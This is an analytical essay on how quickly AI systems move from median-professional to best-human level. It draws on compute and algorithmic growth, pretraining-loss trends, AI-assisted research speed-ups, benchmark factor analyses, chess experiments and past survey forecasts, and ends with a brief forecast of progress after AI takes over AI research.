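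The correlation between brain size and intelligence implies a gain of as much as 6 standard deviations of intelligence for each tenfold increase in computing. A brain ten times larger than average would be about 20 standard deviations above average in size, and each of those corresponds to 0.3 standard deviations of intelligence. If training data has to grow along with brain size, computing grows a hundredfold, and the gain per tenfold increase falls to 3 standard deviations. This refines Grace's estimate from brains and is just as fragile.

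At 6 standard deviations per order of magnitude, AI would go from the level of the median professional to that of the best in about eight months. At 0.7, it would take six years. Greenblatt gives more weight to the record of AI systems than to evidence from brains. That seems right, and it is consistent with the dated crossings. In programming contests, for example, AI took about four and a half years to go from the level of the average contestant to above the best.

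### How fast computing power and spending have grown

The growth rate of computing power is better supported by evidence than the width of the human range. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that the computing used to train notable AI systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Better hardware alone could not explain growth that fast, so the extra growth after 2010 came mostly from larger budgets and longer training. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the most expensive training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016.

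Algorithms improved at the same time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Combined with the growth in training compute, this means effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, close to Greenblatt's figure of 15-fold.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
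|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware under Moore's law | 1.6-fold | 0.2 |
| Training compute before 2010 | 1.5-fold | 0.2 |
| Training compute after 2010 | 4-fold | 0.6 |
| Better algorithms for language models | 2.8-fold | 0.45 |
| Effective compute of recent models (Greenblatt) | 15-fold | 1.2 |

With these figures we can estimate how much of the shortening since chess comes from faster growth. Grace put a standard deviation of chess skill at about 300 points, so five standard deviations are 1500 points. At the average pace of the 49-year crossing, chess programs took about 37 years to gain that much. The estimate for recent models is 3.5 years, about a tenth as long.

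Part of that difference comes from faster growth in effective compute. If software supplied between a third and a half of the gains in chess, effective compute there grew by 0.3 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. For recent models it grows by 1.2, three to four times as fast. The rest of the difference comes from a narrower range. Crossing the same five standard deviations took 11 to 15 orders of magnitude in chess and takes 4.2 for recent models, about a third as many. Faster growth and the narrower range therefore contribute about equally. If hardware gave chess programs 60 rating points per doubling, growth matters more, accounting for a factor of six.

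The comparison is rough because it compares chess players with professionals, and hardware used during play with hardware used for training. But the errors would have to be large to eliminate either factor.

Investment is still growing, but it accounts for less of the recent acceleration than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025.

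Revenue has grown faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Growth in the total could accelerate this way without either of the two main companies speeding up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total's growth rate approaches Anthropic's as Anthropic's share rises.

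*METR Time Horizons* attributes most AI progress to companies buying more chips, and notes that keeping this up after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at their old pace, AI would take about nine years instead of 3.5 to go from the level of the median professional to that of the best. It would probably take even longer, since researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms.

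### Pretraining stood still while AI sped up

The pace of AI progress on mathematics and programming roughly doubled in 2024, even though chip sales were growing more slowly by then. OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss helps explain this. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In the usual units, a loss of 0.99 means the model gives the correct next piece of text a geometric average probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

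Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reports the prediction losses of OpenAI's models and calls progress in prediction key to understanding advances in AI. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. It then barely changed for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

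Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. On Epoch AI's scale, that gap is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss doesn't capture that gain because it measures the raw model before reinforcement learning begins, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

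In a sense, the speed-up of 2024 did come from computing power, though developers' total computing didn't have to grow any faster. They moved computing into reinforcement learning, which had received so little that a tenfold increase still took only a small share of the total. *METR Time Horizons* therefore forecast that the pace would fall once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computing budget. It hasn't fallen so far, perhaps because pretraining began to improve again just as further tenfold increases in reinforcement learning were starting to require much more computing.

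### The sudden fall in loss

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate. OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

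Ordinary growth in compute can't produce such a bend. In the usual scaling law, a loss L falls towards a floor E as effective compute C grows:

L − E = A · C^(−α)

where A and α are constants. The yearly fall in loss is then α times (L − E) times the yearly growth in ln C. Since L − E gets smaller as models improve, loss should fall more and more slowly when compute grows steadily. For it to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute has to grow more than seven times as fast.

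The slow period before 2026 may be the unusual part, though. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released two years of accumulated research in one model around March 2026 and quickly made larger ones. If so, the company was catching up. From GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, loss fell by about 0.06 a year on average. The recent rate is still fast, at about two and a half times that average, but far below seven times.

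The measurements may also exaggerate the bend. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how models split text into pieces. Larger pieces are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress after GPT-4 and made the flat stretch look flatter. The researcher Toby Ord suspects the whole shape is an artifact, though Mowshowitz thinks he is probably wrong. OpenAI also admits that its sample of unseen code is small.

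Capability indexes show no bend of this kind in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on an answer. A model with much better pretraining might then gain less than expected on tests that allow long reasoning. METR has reviewed this hypothesis less carefully than its usual reports. Until someone explains the mismatch, the fall in loss is weak evidence that crossings have become seven times, or even twice, as fast.

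### AI as a research worker

If progress sped up while computing power grew no faster, research must have become more productive. METR looked for this at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as in October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

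METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI doing research work accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, the rate without that help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

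A doubling is plausible given how AI helps with the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The whole job then takes 56% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The other half, such as deciding what to try and waiting for experiments, soon limits any further speed-up.

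The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also says the public models alone can be read as a single jump, at the model Mythos, with no change of pace before or after. The unreleased models that Anthropic showed METR make that reading hard to defend.

A jump could still account for part of it. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line, and found that progress after the jump was 1.63 times as fast as before. This also fits the points quite well, and there are too few points to tell which description is right.

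A more serious objection is that Anthropic may have sped up for the same reason as OpenAI, only later. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 speed-up happened at OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's models show no change of pace that year, but a similar doubling in late 2025. So each company may have sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, and AI research assistants may have had little to do with it.

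METR's figures give this some support. When models from all developers are included, the speed-up since October 2025 falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times, as we would expect if Anthropic was partly catching up. METR offers two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. But METR also took into account evidence it couldn't publish, including estimates of algorithmic progress, when it reached its 80% figure.

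For the field as a whole, a 1.4-fold speedup is the safer estimate. Applied to Greenblatt's growth rate, it shortens the crossing from the median professional to the best from 3.5 years to 2.5. Anthropic's estimate of 1.9 would shorten it to 1.8 years. AI systems have probably shortened crossings by speeding up AI research, but they can't explain much of the long decline in crossing times since chess, because they contributed almost nothing to that research before about 2025.

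### Where the formula fails

Effective compute is a partly circular measure. We can count chips and training time, but we can only infer how much the algorithms have improved from the results. When hardware explains too little of a crossing, as in chess, we attribute the rest to better software, so no result could show that the total is wrong.

The formula also gives only an average, so it misses uneven progress. Go programs stayed around the level of the strongest amateurs from 2011 to 2015, though better hardware should have added 80 to 160 Elo points over those four years if it helped them as much as it helps chess programs. AlphaGo then went from professional level to above the best human in two years, which the average growth of computing power doesn't predict either.

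Growth in computing power explains the differences between skills even less well. Developers of household robots could buy the same chips as developers of programming models over the same years, but made far less progress. Saying that the human range in chores is very wide would only restate the problem. Robots seem to lack practice with real objects, which more computing power can provide only where simulators are good enough.

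The formula also does not explain the width. Measured in standard deviations of human skill, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about three times as much skill to a recent model as it did to a chess program. This difference accounts for about half of the shortening since chess, and growth in chips, budgets and research staff does not explain why the same increase now adds more skill.

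## Do general-purpose models cross the human range faster than systems built for one task?

A recent model may gain more skill from a tenfold increase in effective compute because it doesn't have to learn each task from nothing. The chess program of 1957 started with only the rules and its programmers' advice about good positions, which were no use for any other task. A general-purpose model has trained on a large share of the text on the internet before it is given a new test, so it can follow the questions and has seen many of the facts and methods it needs.

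### How pretraining shortens a crossing

GPQA, the science test, shows the effect of this head start. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, eight months before the test, so nobody could have trained it on the questions. It still did slightly better than skilled people from other fields. AI was therefore already inside the human range when the test appeared, and had crossed the lower part before any such test existed. So pretraining can shorten the time measured on a new test even if AI's full climb from beginner level was no faster.

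Training with automatic checking then raises the score. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer or runs the code, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to a correct result. No person has to mark the work, so a developer can run millions of attempts.

This training only works if some attempts succeed. In a hundred attempts, a model that solves a problem one time in ten will produce about ten successes to reinforce, while a model that solves it one time in a million will almost certainly produce none. Pretraining can raise a model's success rate enough for this training to work.

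*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) measured how pretraining and post-training interact in chess, where the researchers could control what the models had seen. They pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, showed them examples of written reasoning, and then trained them on chess puzzles with checkable answers. A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would do after a given amount of puzzle training. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster during the puzzle stage. A model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

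Pretraining seems to make a model start out more skilled and improve faster. This could partly explain why extra computing now adds more skill than it did in chess programs. But the models in the experiment were more than a hundred times smaller than the leading ones, and nobody has shown that the relationship holds at the larger size.

### AlphaZero's four hours

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the best-known early case of one method crossing several human ranges. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but no human games or advice on strategy. It learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was winning, and a search used those estimates to find better moves. The network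 was then trained to predict the search's choices and the results of the games, which made the next search stronger.

| Game | Program that AlphaZero passed | Time to pass it | Full training run | Games against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 9 hours | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours | 12 hours | 24 million |
| Go | the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | 8 hours | 34 hours | 21 million |

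After its full training run, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, a lead of about 100 Elo points. Stockfish was already far stronger than any person. AlphaZero therefore went from random play to well beyond the best human in less than four hours.

Those four hours are how long one system trained, not how long the field took to cross the human range. AlphaZero didn't shorten that time, because other programs had already beaten the human champions in all three games, and in chess they had done so more than a decade earlier.

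Training hours are also a poor measure of the work involved. AlphaZero's self-play ran on 5,000 specialised chips, and a single chip would have needed more than two years to do what they did in the first four hours. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, reports that the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol trained for several months, and that its successor AlphaGo Zero overtook it after 36 hours. AlphaZero overtook the same version after eight hours. The learning method improved and the hardware changed between these programs, so the fall from months to hours doesn't measure the effect of either one alone.

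The method took decades to develop. Silver and colleagues list earlier chess programs that learned to judge positions instead of relying entirely on hand-written rules. NeuroChess (1995) won only 13% of its games against an ordinary program that looked two moves ahead. KnightCap reached the level of a human master by 2000, Giraffe was comparable to an international master in 2015, and DeepChess played like a strong grandmaster in 2016. Programs that learned in this way took about 17 years to go from master to far above the best human. Chess programs in general had taken 15 to 24 years to go from master to beating or clearly surpassing the world champion, so research on learning programs progressed no faster.

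AlphaZero made it easier to build a superhuman program for another board game, because it used the same network design and nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. Anyone who invented a similar game in 2018 could have expected a superhuman program for it within days. If a method takes thirty years to develop and then masters a new game every day, the first crossing takes thirty years and the next hundred take little more than three months altogether.

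DeepMind used the same method for each game but trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each one, so nothing the program learned in chess helped it at Go. With a language model, the learned knowledge carries over between tasks too, and one copy can take every test.

### One crossing recorded many times

A single release of a general-purpose model can therefore pass many human baselines at once. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 passed both the gold medallist's score on MATH and the experts' score on GPQA. A chart shows these as two lines reaching human level, but both crossings have the same cause, so the second adds little evidence to the first.

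In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found that two numbers per model account for more than 90% of the variation in scores, and that the first alone accounts for 78% to 90%. The first is roughly the model's general strength, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second separates some kinds of task, such as working with very long texts and competition mathematics. They could predict a model's other scores from its scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, with a typical error of about four points.

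The 90% figure is based on limited data. Companies report results on different benchmarks, so 77% of the table was empty, and the percentages come from small blocks of the table with no missing scores. The block with the most benchmarks had 13, but only six models.

Other collections of benchmark scores also have one large factor, though the share of the variation it explains differs a lot. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation to it, across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes only about half to it, across a wider range of tests.

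A formula in Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, turns these percentages into an effective number of separate abilities. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the variation that each factor explains, the number is

d = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Five unrelated tests would have five factors that each explain 20% of the variation, so d would be 5. If one factor explained everything, d would be 1. Krakauer found that the first factor explained 90% of the variation across five common tests and 19 models, which makes d about 1.2. If p₁ is the share explained by the first factor, d can't exceed 1/p₁², so it is at most 1.8 when that share is 75% and at most 4 when it is half. By this measure, dozens of benchmarks contain about as much separate information as one to four unrelated benchmarks.

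The true number could be higher, because all of these studies mix old and new models. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so even unrelated skills appear correlated, as height and vocabulary do among children of different ages. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and warns that a wide range of release dates pushes such correlations up. Among models released since September 2024, Krakauer's first factor explained only 64% of the variation across four tests. That raises d to about 1.9, but the estimate rests on only four models.

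This problem matters less for counting crossings. Two skills may be quite separate inside a model and still improve in the same month because one company released a better model. The second crossing would then add little evidence that AI progress has sped up. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports similar scores for two of these skills. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 came out 14 months apart and differ by 20 points, so the six-point gap between mathematics and software engineering equals about four months of progress at that pace.

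The distance between two human levels differs from test to test. If general ability rises at one pace, the crossing time on each test is that distance divided by the pace. The nine language-model cases would then cover nine distances but provide evidence of only one pace, or of a few if the pace changed.

Grouping the nine by when they ended leaves few independent cases:

- MMLU ended in December 2023, with a large pretrained model.
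- MATH and GPQA ended in September 2024, with the first reasoning models.
- Programming, the informatics Olympiad, mathematics and the two ARC tests ended between mid-2026 and November 2026, if we count ARC-AGI-3's adapted setup.
- The Remote Labor Index hasn't ended.

That makes about three finished events, and all three upper crossings belong to the last one. Two of those crossings are in programming. Different companies completed some of the crossings, but they used similar methods, data and chips. A fair count of independent upper crossings by language models is therefore one or two.

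This weakens the reply to truncation. If upper crossings had always been equally likely to take any length of time from 1 to 18 years, the one in programming would have had a 1-in-17 chance of finishing by December 2026. The one in mathematics started five months earlier, so its chance would have been about 1 in 12. If the two were independent, the chance of both finishing by then would have been about 1 in 200. If they are really one crossing, mathematics adds almost no evidence, and the chance stays close to 1 in 17.

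### Language models at chess

If pretraining and automatic checking explain the fast crossings, AI should take longer to cross the human range in skills that lack either one. The skills covered so far roughly fit this prediction.

| | Easy to check automatically | Hard to check automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of relevant text | mathematics, programming: fast | designing research: slow |
| Little relevant text | chess: see below | household chores: slow |

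This table is a weak test, since anyone who fills it in already knows which skills were slow. Persuasion doesn't fit neatly either, because the feedback comes quickly but from people. Chess is a better test because a computer can judge every game perfectly, but chess makes up only a small part of the text that models train on. Language models should play it badly unless somebody trains them for it.

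General-purpose language models played chess badly at first. Liu, He and colleagues tested 13 of them in *ChessArena*, and none could beat a program that imitates amateurs. Some lost to an opponent that moved at random. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated o3, at its low-effort setting, at about 758, roughly a beginner's rating. Chessdom gives o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 from a different competition in August 2025. These two ratings of the same model differ by more than 900 points, so only results from the same leaderboard are worth comparing.

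*AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists GPT-5.5 first on the LLM Chess leaderboard in May 2026 with 1532 points, 774 more than o3, which had come out 13 months earlier. At the pace of chess programs between 1966 and 1988, the same gain would have taken 17 years.

In October 2026, the general-purpose models Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol were still far below grandmaster level at chess, a game that chess programs had mastered twenty years earlier. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rated Gemini at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 on the scale of the website Lichess, after 32 games each. The median grandmaster has a Lichess rating of 2730, and Gemini would score less than 5% against such a player. In mathematics, AI produced results beyond the best mathematicians that same month.

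The explanation predicts the low level, but it fits the fast rise less well. General improvements in reasoning may carry over to chess, and developers may also have begun to train for it. Google has some reason to, since it publicises its models' chess results. Its *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that two Gemini 3 models led Game Arena's chess ratings, well ahead of the previous generation. We can't separate the two effects without knowing what the companies trained on.

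Experiments that train language models on chess are more informative. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) rewarded models for each move based on how a strong chess network rated it. All the models stopped improving well below the level of human experts. Training them first on o3's written reasoning did not raise the level they reached. The models seemed to lack basic knowledge of chess, and the researchers suspect that similar training works in mathematics because pretraining includes so much mathematics.

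Bhaskar and colleagues supplied the missing knowledge by connecting a small language model to Leela, a neural network that plays chess at close to superhuman level. They trained the language model to answer questions about a position using Leela's internal signals. After the language model was also trained on examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol, the combined model was rated 1782. Without Leela, or without the question-answering training, the rating was 514, the same as for a model that lost every game.

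Seven rounds of further training then raised the combined model's rating to 2697, almost the level of the median grandmaster. In each round the model analysed the positions after its most promising moves, a second language model merged the analyses into one explanation, and the chess program Stockfish helped filter out mistakes. Automatic checking thus helped much more here, where the model already had the knowledge, than in the experiment where it didn't. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the controlled study of pretraining supports the same conclusion.

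### Was Grace right to doubt it?

In 2015 Grace saw no clear reason why a more general method should progress faster than a narrow one. The evidence at the time came from chess, Go, poker and backgammon programs, which used different algorithms for different games. Less than three years later, AlphaZero played three games with one algorithm.

In any single skill, general-purpose models don't seem to have crossed the human range much faster than specialised systems. Language models went from professional level to above the best human in programming hardly faster than AlphaGo, which could only play Go, had done in its game ten years earlier, and AlphaGo used far less computing power. In chess, Bhaskar and colleagues' specialised model beats general-purpose models with about a thousand times as many parameters, and ordinary chess programs are stronger still. Where a system has been built for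 one task, it has often crossed the human range before general-purpose models did.

Grace's argument was wrong about how skills combine, because many skills now improve together in one model instead of separately. Grace did allow for an exception if general AI could use more training data, which is close to what happened.

How far this extends depends on why the skills rise together, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the scores, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, and the scores rise together because customers want all the skills and developers pay for them. Benchmark scores look almost the same in both worlds.

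The second-largest factor in Epoch AI's data separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. They were good at long tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and the gains apparently didn't spread to everything else. AI companies also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which is further evidence because developers in a deep world would need less of it.

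Epoch AI's limited data showed no speed-up on WeirdML when reasoning models arrived. This also fits the contingent picture, since a deep ability should have raised those scores as well. The rapid rise in chess is evidence against that picture if developers weren't training for chess.

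## What does the record imply for skills AI has not yet crossed?

Each explanation for the shorter crossings leads to a different forecast for the skills AI hasn't crossed. One useful example is leading a research project, which means choosing the question, deciding which experiments to run and noticing when the results don't support the conclusion. AI agents did this badly in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues. If AI reaches the level of the median professional researcher in the next few years, how long will it then take to reach the level of the best?

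### Three forecasts for leading a research project

If growth in effective compute is why crossing times have shortened, the time AI takes to cross the human range in a new skill depends on when it starts. By Greenblatt's figures, the gap between the median human and the best is 4.2 orders of magnitude of effective compute, or 3.5 years of growth at the recent pace. But the podcast host Rob Wiblin expects that pace to fall around 2030. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he explains that AI companies have grown partly by taking chips that would otherwise have gone into phones, computers and games consoles, and that by then they will be using a huge share of all the chips made.

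The table shows how long the crossing would take if training compute stopped growing at the start of 2030 and only algorithms kept improving, at 0.45 orders of magnitude a year.

| AI reaches the median researcher at the start of | Time to the best researcher | AI reaches the best researcher in |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4.3 years | 2031 |
| 2028 | 6 years | 2034 |
| 2029 | 7.7 years | 2036 |

Each year of delay at the start delays the end by 2.7 years. A complete stop is unlikely, though algorithms would probably also improve more slowly without new chips to test them on.

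If general-purpose models are the main reason, AI should cross different parts of the job at different speeds. It should soon pass the best people at programming and running experiments, where a computer can check most of the work. It should take longer to pass them at choosing good research questions, because published papers mostly report what worked, and it can take years to find out whether a project was worth doing.

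AI is already further along on work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. That is 4.3 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at METR's latest rate. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's, which puts those tasks four to six months behind METR's. Leading a project is harder to check than most of those tasks, so it should lag further, but nobody has measured by how much.

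The lag depends on how far training on checkable tasks improves a model at everything else, which Wiblin counts among the biggest unknowns in forecasting AI. Anthropic has published one relevant test, using its staff's past research decisions. The model Mythos suggested a better direction 64% of the time when staff thought they had chosen the wrong one, but only 20% of the time when they thought they had chosen well. AI models judged which direction was better, so even the 20% may be too high.

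If the choice of tests has produced the trend, past durations are little help in predicting how long the remaining skills will take. Someone will probably publish a benchmark for research leadership, and AI may pass its human baseline within a year, but that would mostly reflect how close AI already was when the benchmark came out. The best guide to the skill itself would be the range of times that upper crossings have taken, from a year and a half in programming to 18 years in chess, starting from about grandmaster level in both. That range leaves out any slow crossings still under way.

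The second explanation fits research best. Computing power has grown quickly for years without making AI good at leading projects, and the difference between chess and programming doesn't depend on benchmarks. This explanation implies that AI will cross the range of human skill quickly in the engineering part of research and more slowly in the judgment part, though how long the slower crossing will take is unknown.

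### How past forecasts turned out

In surveys, AI researchers have forecast when AI will reach specific milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a mid-2016 survey of 352 researchers, at least 24 of whom considered each milestone. Grace's group ran similar surveys in 2022 and October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Each forecast in the table is the date by which respondents collectively gave AI a 50% chance of reaching the milestone.

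| Milestone | Survey | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | early 2020 | 2019: the program Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player poker |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2016 | mid-2022 | December 2018: AlphaStar beat a strong professional, though not the best |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | early 2022 | not yet |
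| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2016 | 2059 | largely met in October 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | November 2026: the Riemann hypothesis |

The Putnam date comes from a November 2025 report by the Chinese company DeepSeek that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's questions. The best human got 90. The model took the test after the contest, but its margin over the best human is large. AI has perhaps not fully met the milestone for theorems, which also requires it to think up the theorem, because OpenAI had given its model the problems.

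The poker forecast was about right, and the StarCraft forecast was probably somewhat too late. The mathematics forecasts were decades too late, and the laundry forecast was several years too early. The error on the Riemann hypothesis is a little larger than it looks, because the 2023 survey counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to.

Researchers had begun to revise their forecasts before these results. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates for the 32 milestones included in both moved 1.0 year earlier on average. Since a year had also passed, the remaining wait fell by about two years. But 11 of the 32 dates moved later, and even after GPT-4 the respondents thought AI was 27 years away from solving a Millennium Prize problem.

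The researchers also disagreed widely, which an average date does not show. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists how 18 people in the 2016 survey answered when asked how long it would take for AI to have an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants. The answers ranged from 5 years to 1,000, with a median of 35, and about three quarters of them gave a date that was too late.

The wording of a question affected forecasts almost as much as who answered it. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents asked to name the year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away.

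### The start is harder to predict than the pace

A forecast of when AI will pass the best human combines two guesses, one about when AI will enter the human range and one about how long it will take to cross it. Respondents gave only the final date, so we can't separate the two guesses directly, but the state of AI in 2016 helps us estimate them.

Poker and StarCraft programs were already well past beginner level by then, so respondents mainly had to judge how long the rest of the crossing would take, and they said about four years for poker and six for StarCraft. In mathematics, AI was still far below the human range. If respondents expected the upper part of that crossing to take about five years too, they must have expected AI to reach the level of a strong student around 2045. AI reached it in 2024, with a silver medal at the mathematical Olympiad, and then took about 16 months to pass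 the best Putnam score. On this reading, respondents were off by about 20 years on when the upper part of the crossing would start, and by less than four on how long it would take.

This is only an inference. Someone who expected mathematics to go like chess, with 15 years or more between strong amateur and champion, would have made a much larger error about how long the crossing would take. The forecast for laundry supports the same conclusion, because it was wrong in the opposite direction for the same reason. In 2016 robots could hardly fold clothes, and respondents expected them to enter the human range much sooner than they did.

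Once AI is inside the human range, forecasters have done much better. The Policy Lab's trend line gave 29 months from domain expert to top performer, and in mathematics AI took about 17. Other recent forecasts were about the pace alone:

- In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the time horizon on METR's software tasks would rise from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this was much too low, and guessed over 100 hours instead. At METR's later doubling time, the 12 hours measured in February would become about 80 by December. Progress was then nearly twice as fast as the first forecast implied.
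- The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its authors, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75%.
- Greenblatt had thought in early 2025 that a horizon of eight hours by that August was plausible. The best model reached about two. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, described progress as only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

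The first two forecasts and the Policy Lab's were wrong about the pace by less than a factor of two. Two predicted too slow a pace and one too fast. Those errors are much smaller than missing by decades. The start date is therefore the least reliable part of any forecast for household chores, which AI has barely started to cross, and the time AI took to cross other skills doesn't help predict it.

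### From the best researcher to something better

Crossing times also appear in forecasts of what happens after AI passes the best researchers. If AI systems then take over AI research, progress may speed up, and people want to know how far beyond human level it would go in the first year. Redwood Research's essay by Greenblatt uses the human range as the ruler:

- Suppose AI took two years to go from the level of the median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers, at the normal pace of progress.
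- Suppose that in the year after AI takes over the research, the field makes five years' worth of normal progress.
- AI then improves by 5 / 2, or 2.5, further gaps of the same size.

Greenblatt puts the median employee 1.5 standard deviations above the median of the wider field and the best few 4.5 above it. Each gap is therefore 3 standard deviations, and the year adds 7.5. The two years are an assumption, but Greenblatt's estimates of how fast AI gains skill give almost the same time, 2.1 years.

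The method goes wrong if progress had already sped up during the crossing. Suppose AI reaches the median employee's level at the start of 2027 and takes over the research at the start of 2028, with progress during 2027 at three times its normal pace. The gap took one calendar year but three years' worth of normal progress. If the next year brings five years' worth, it adds 5 / 3, or about 1.7, gaps, rather than the five we would get without correcting for the faster pace in 2027.

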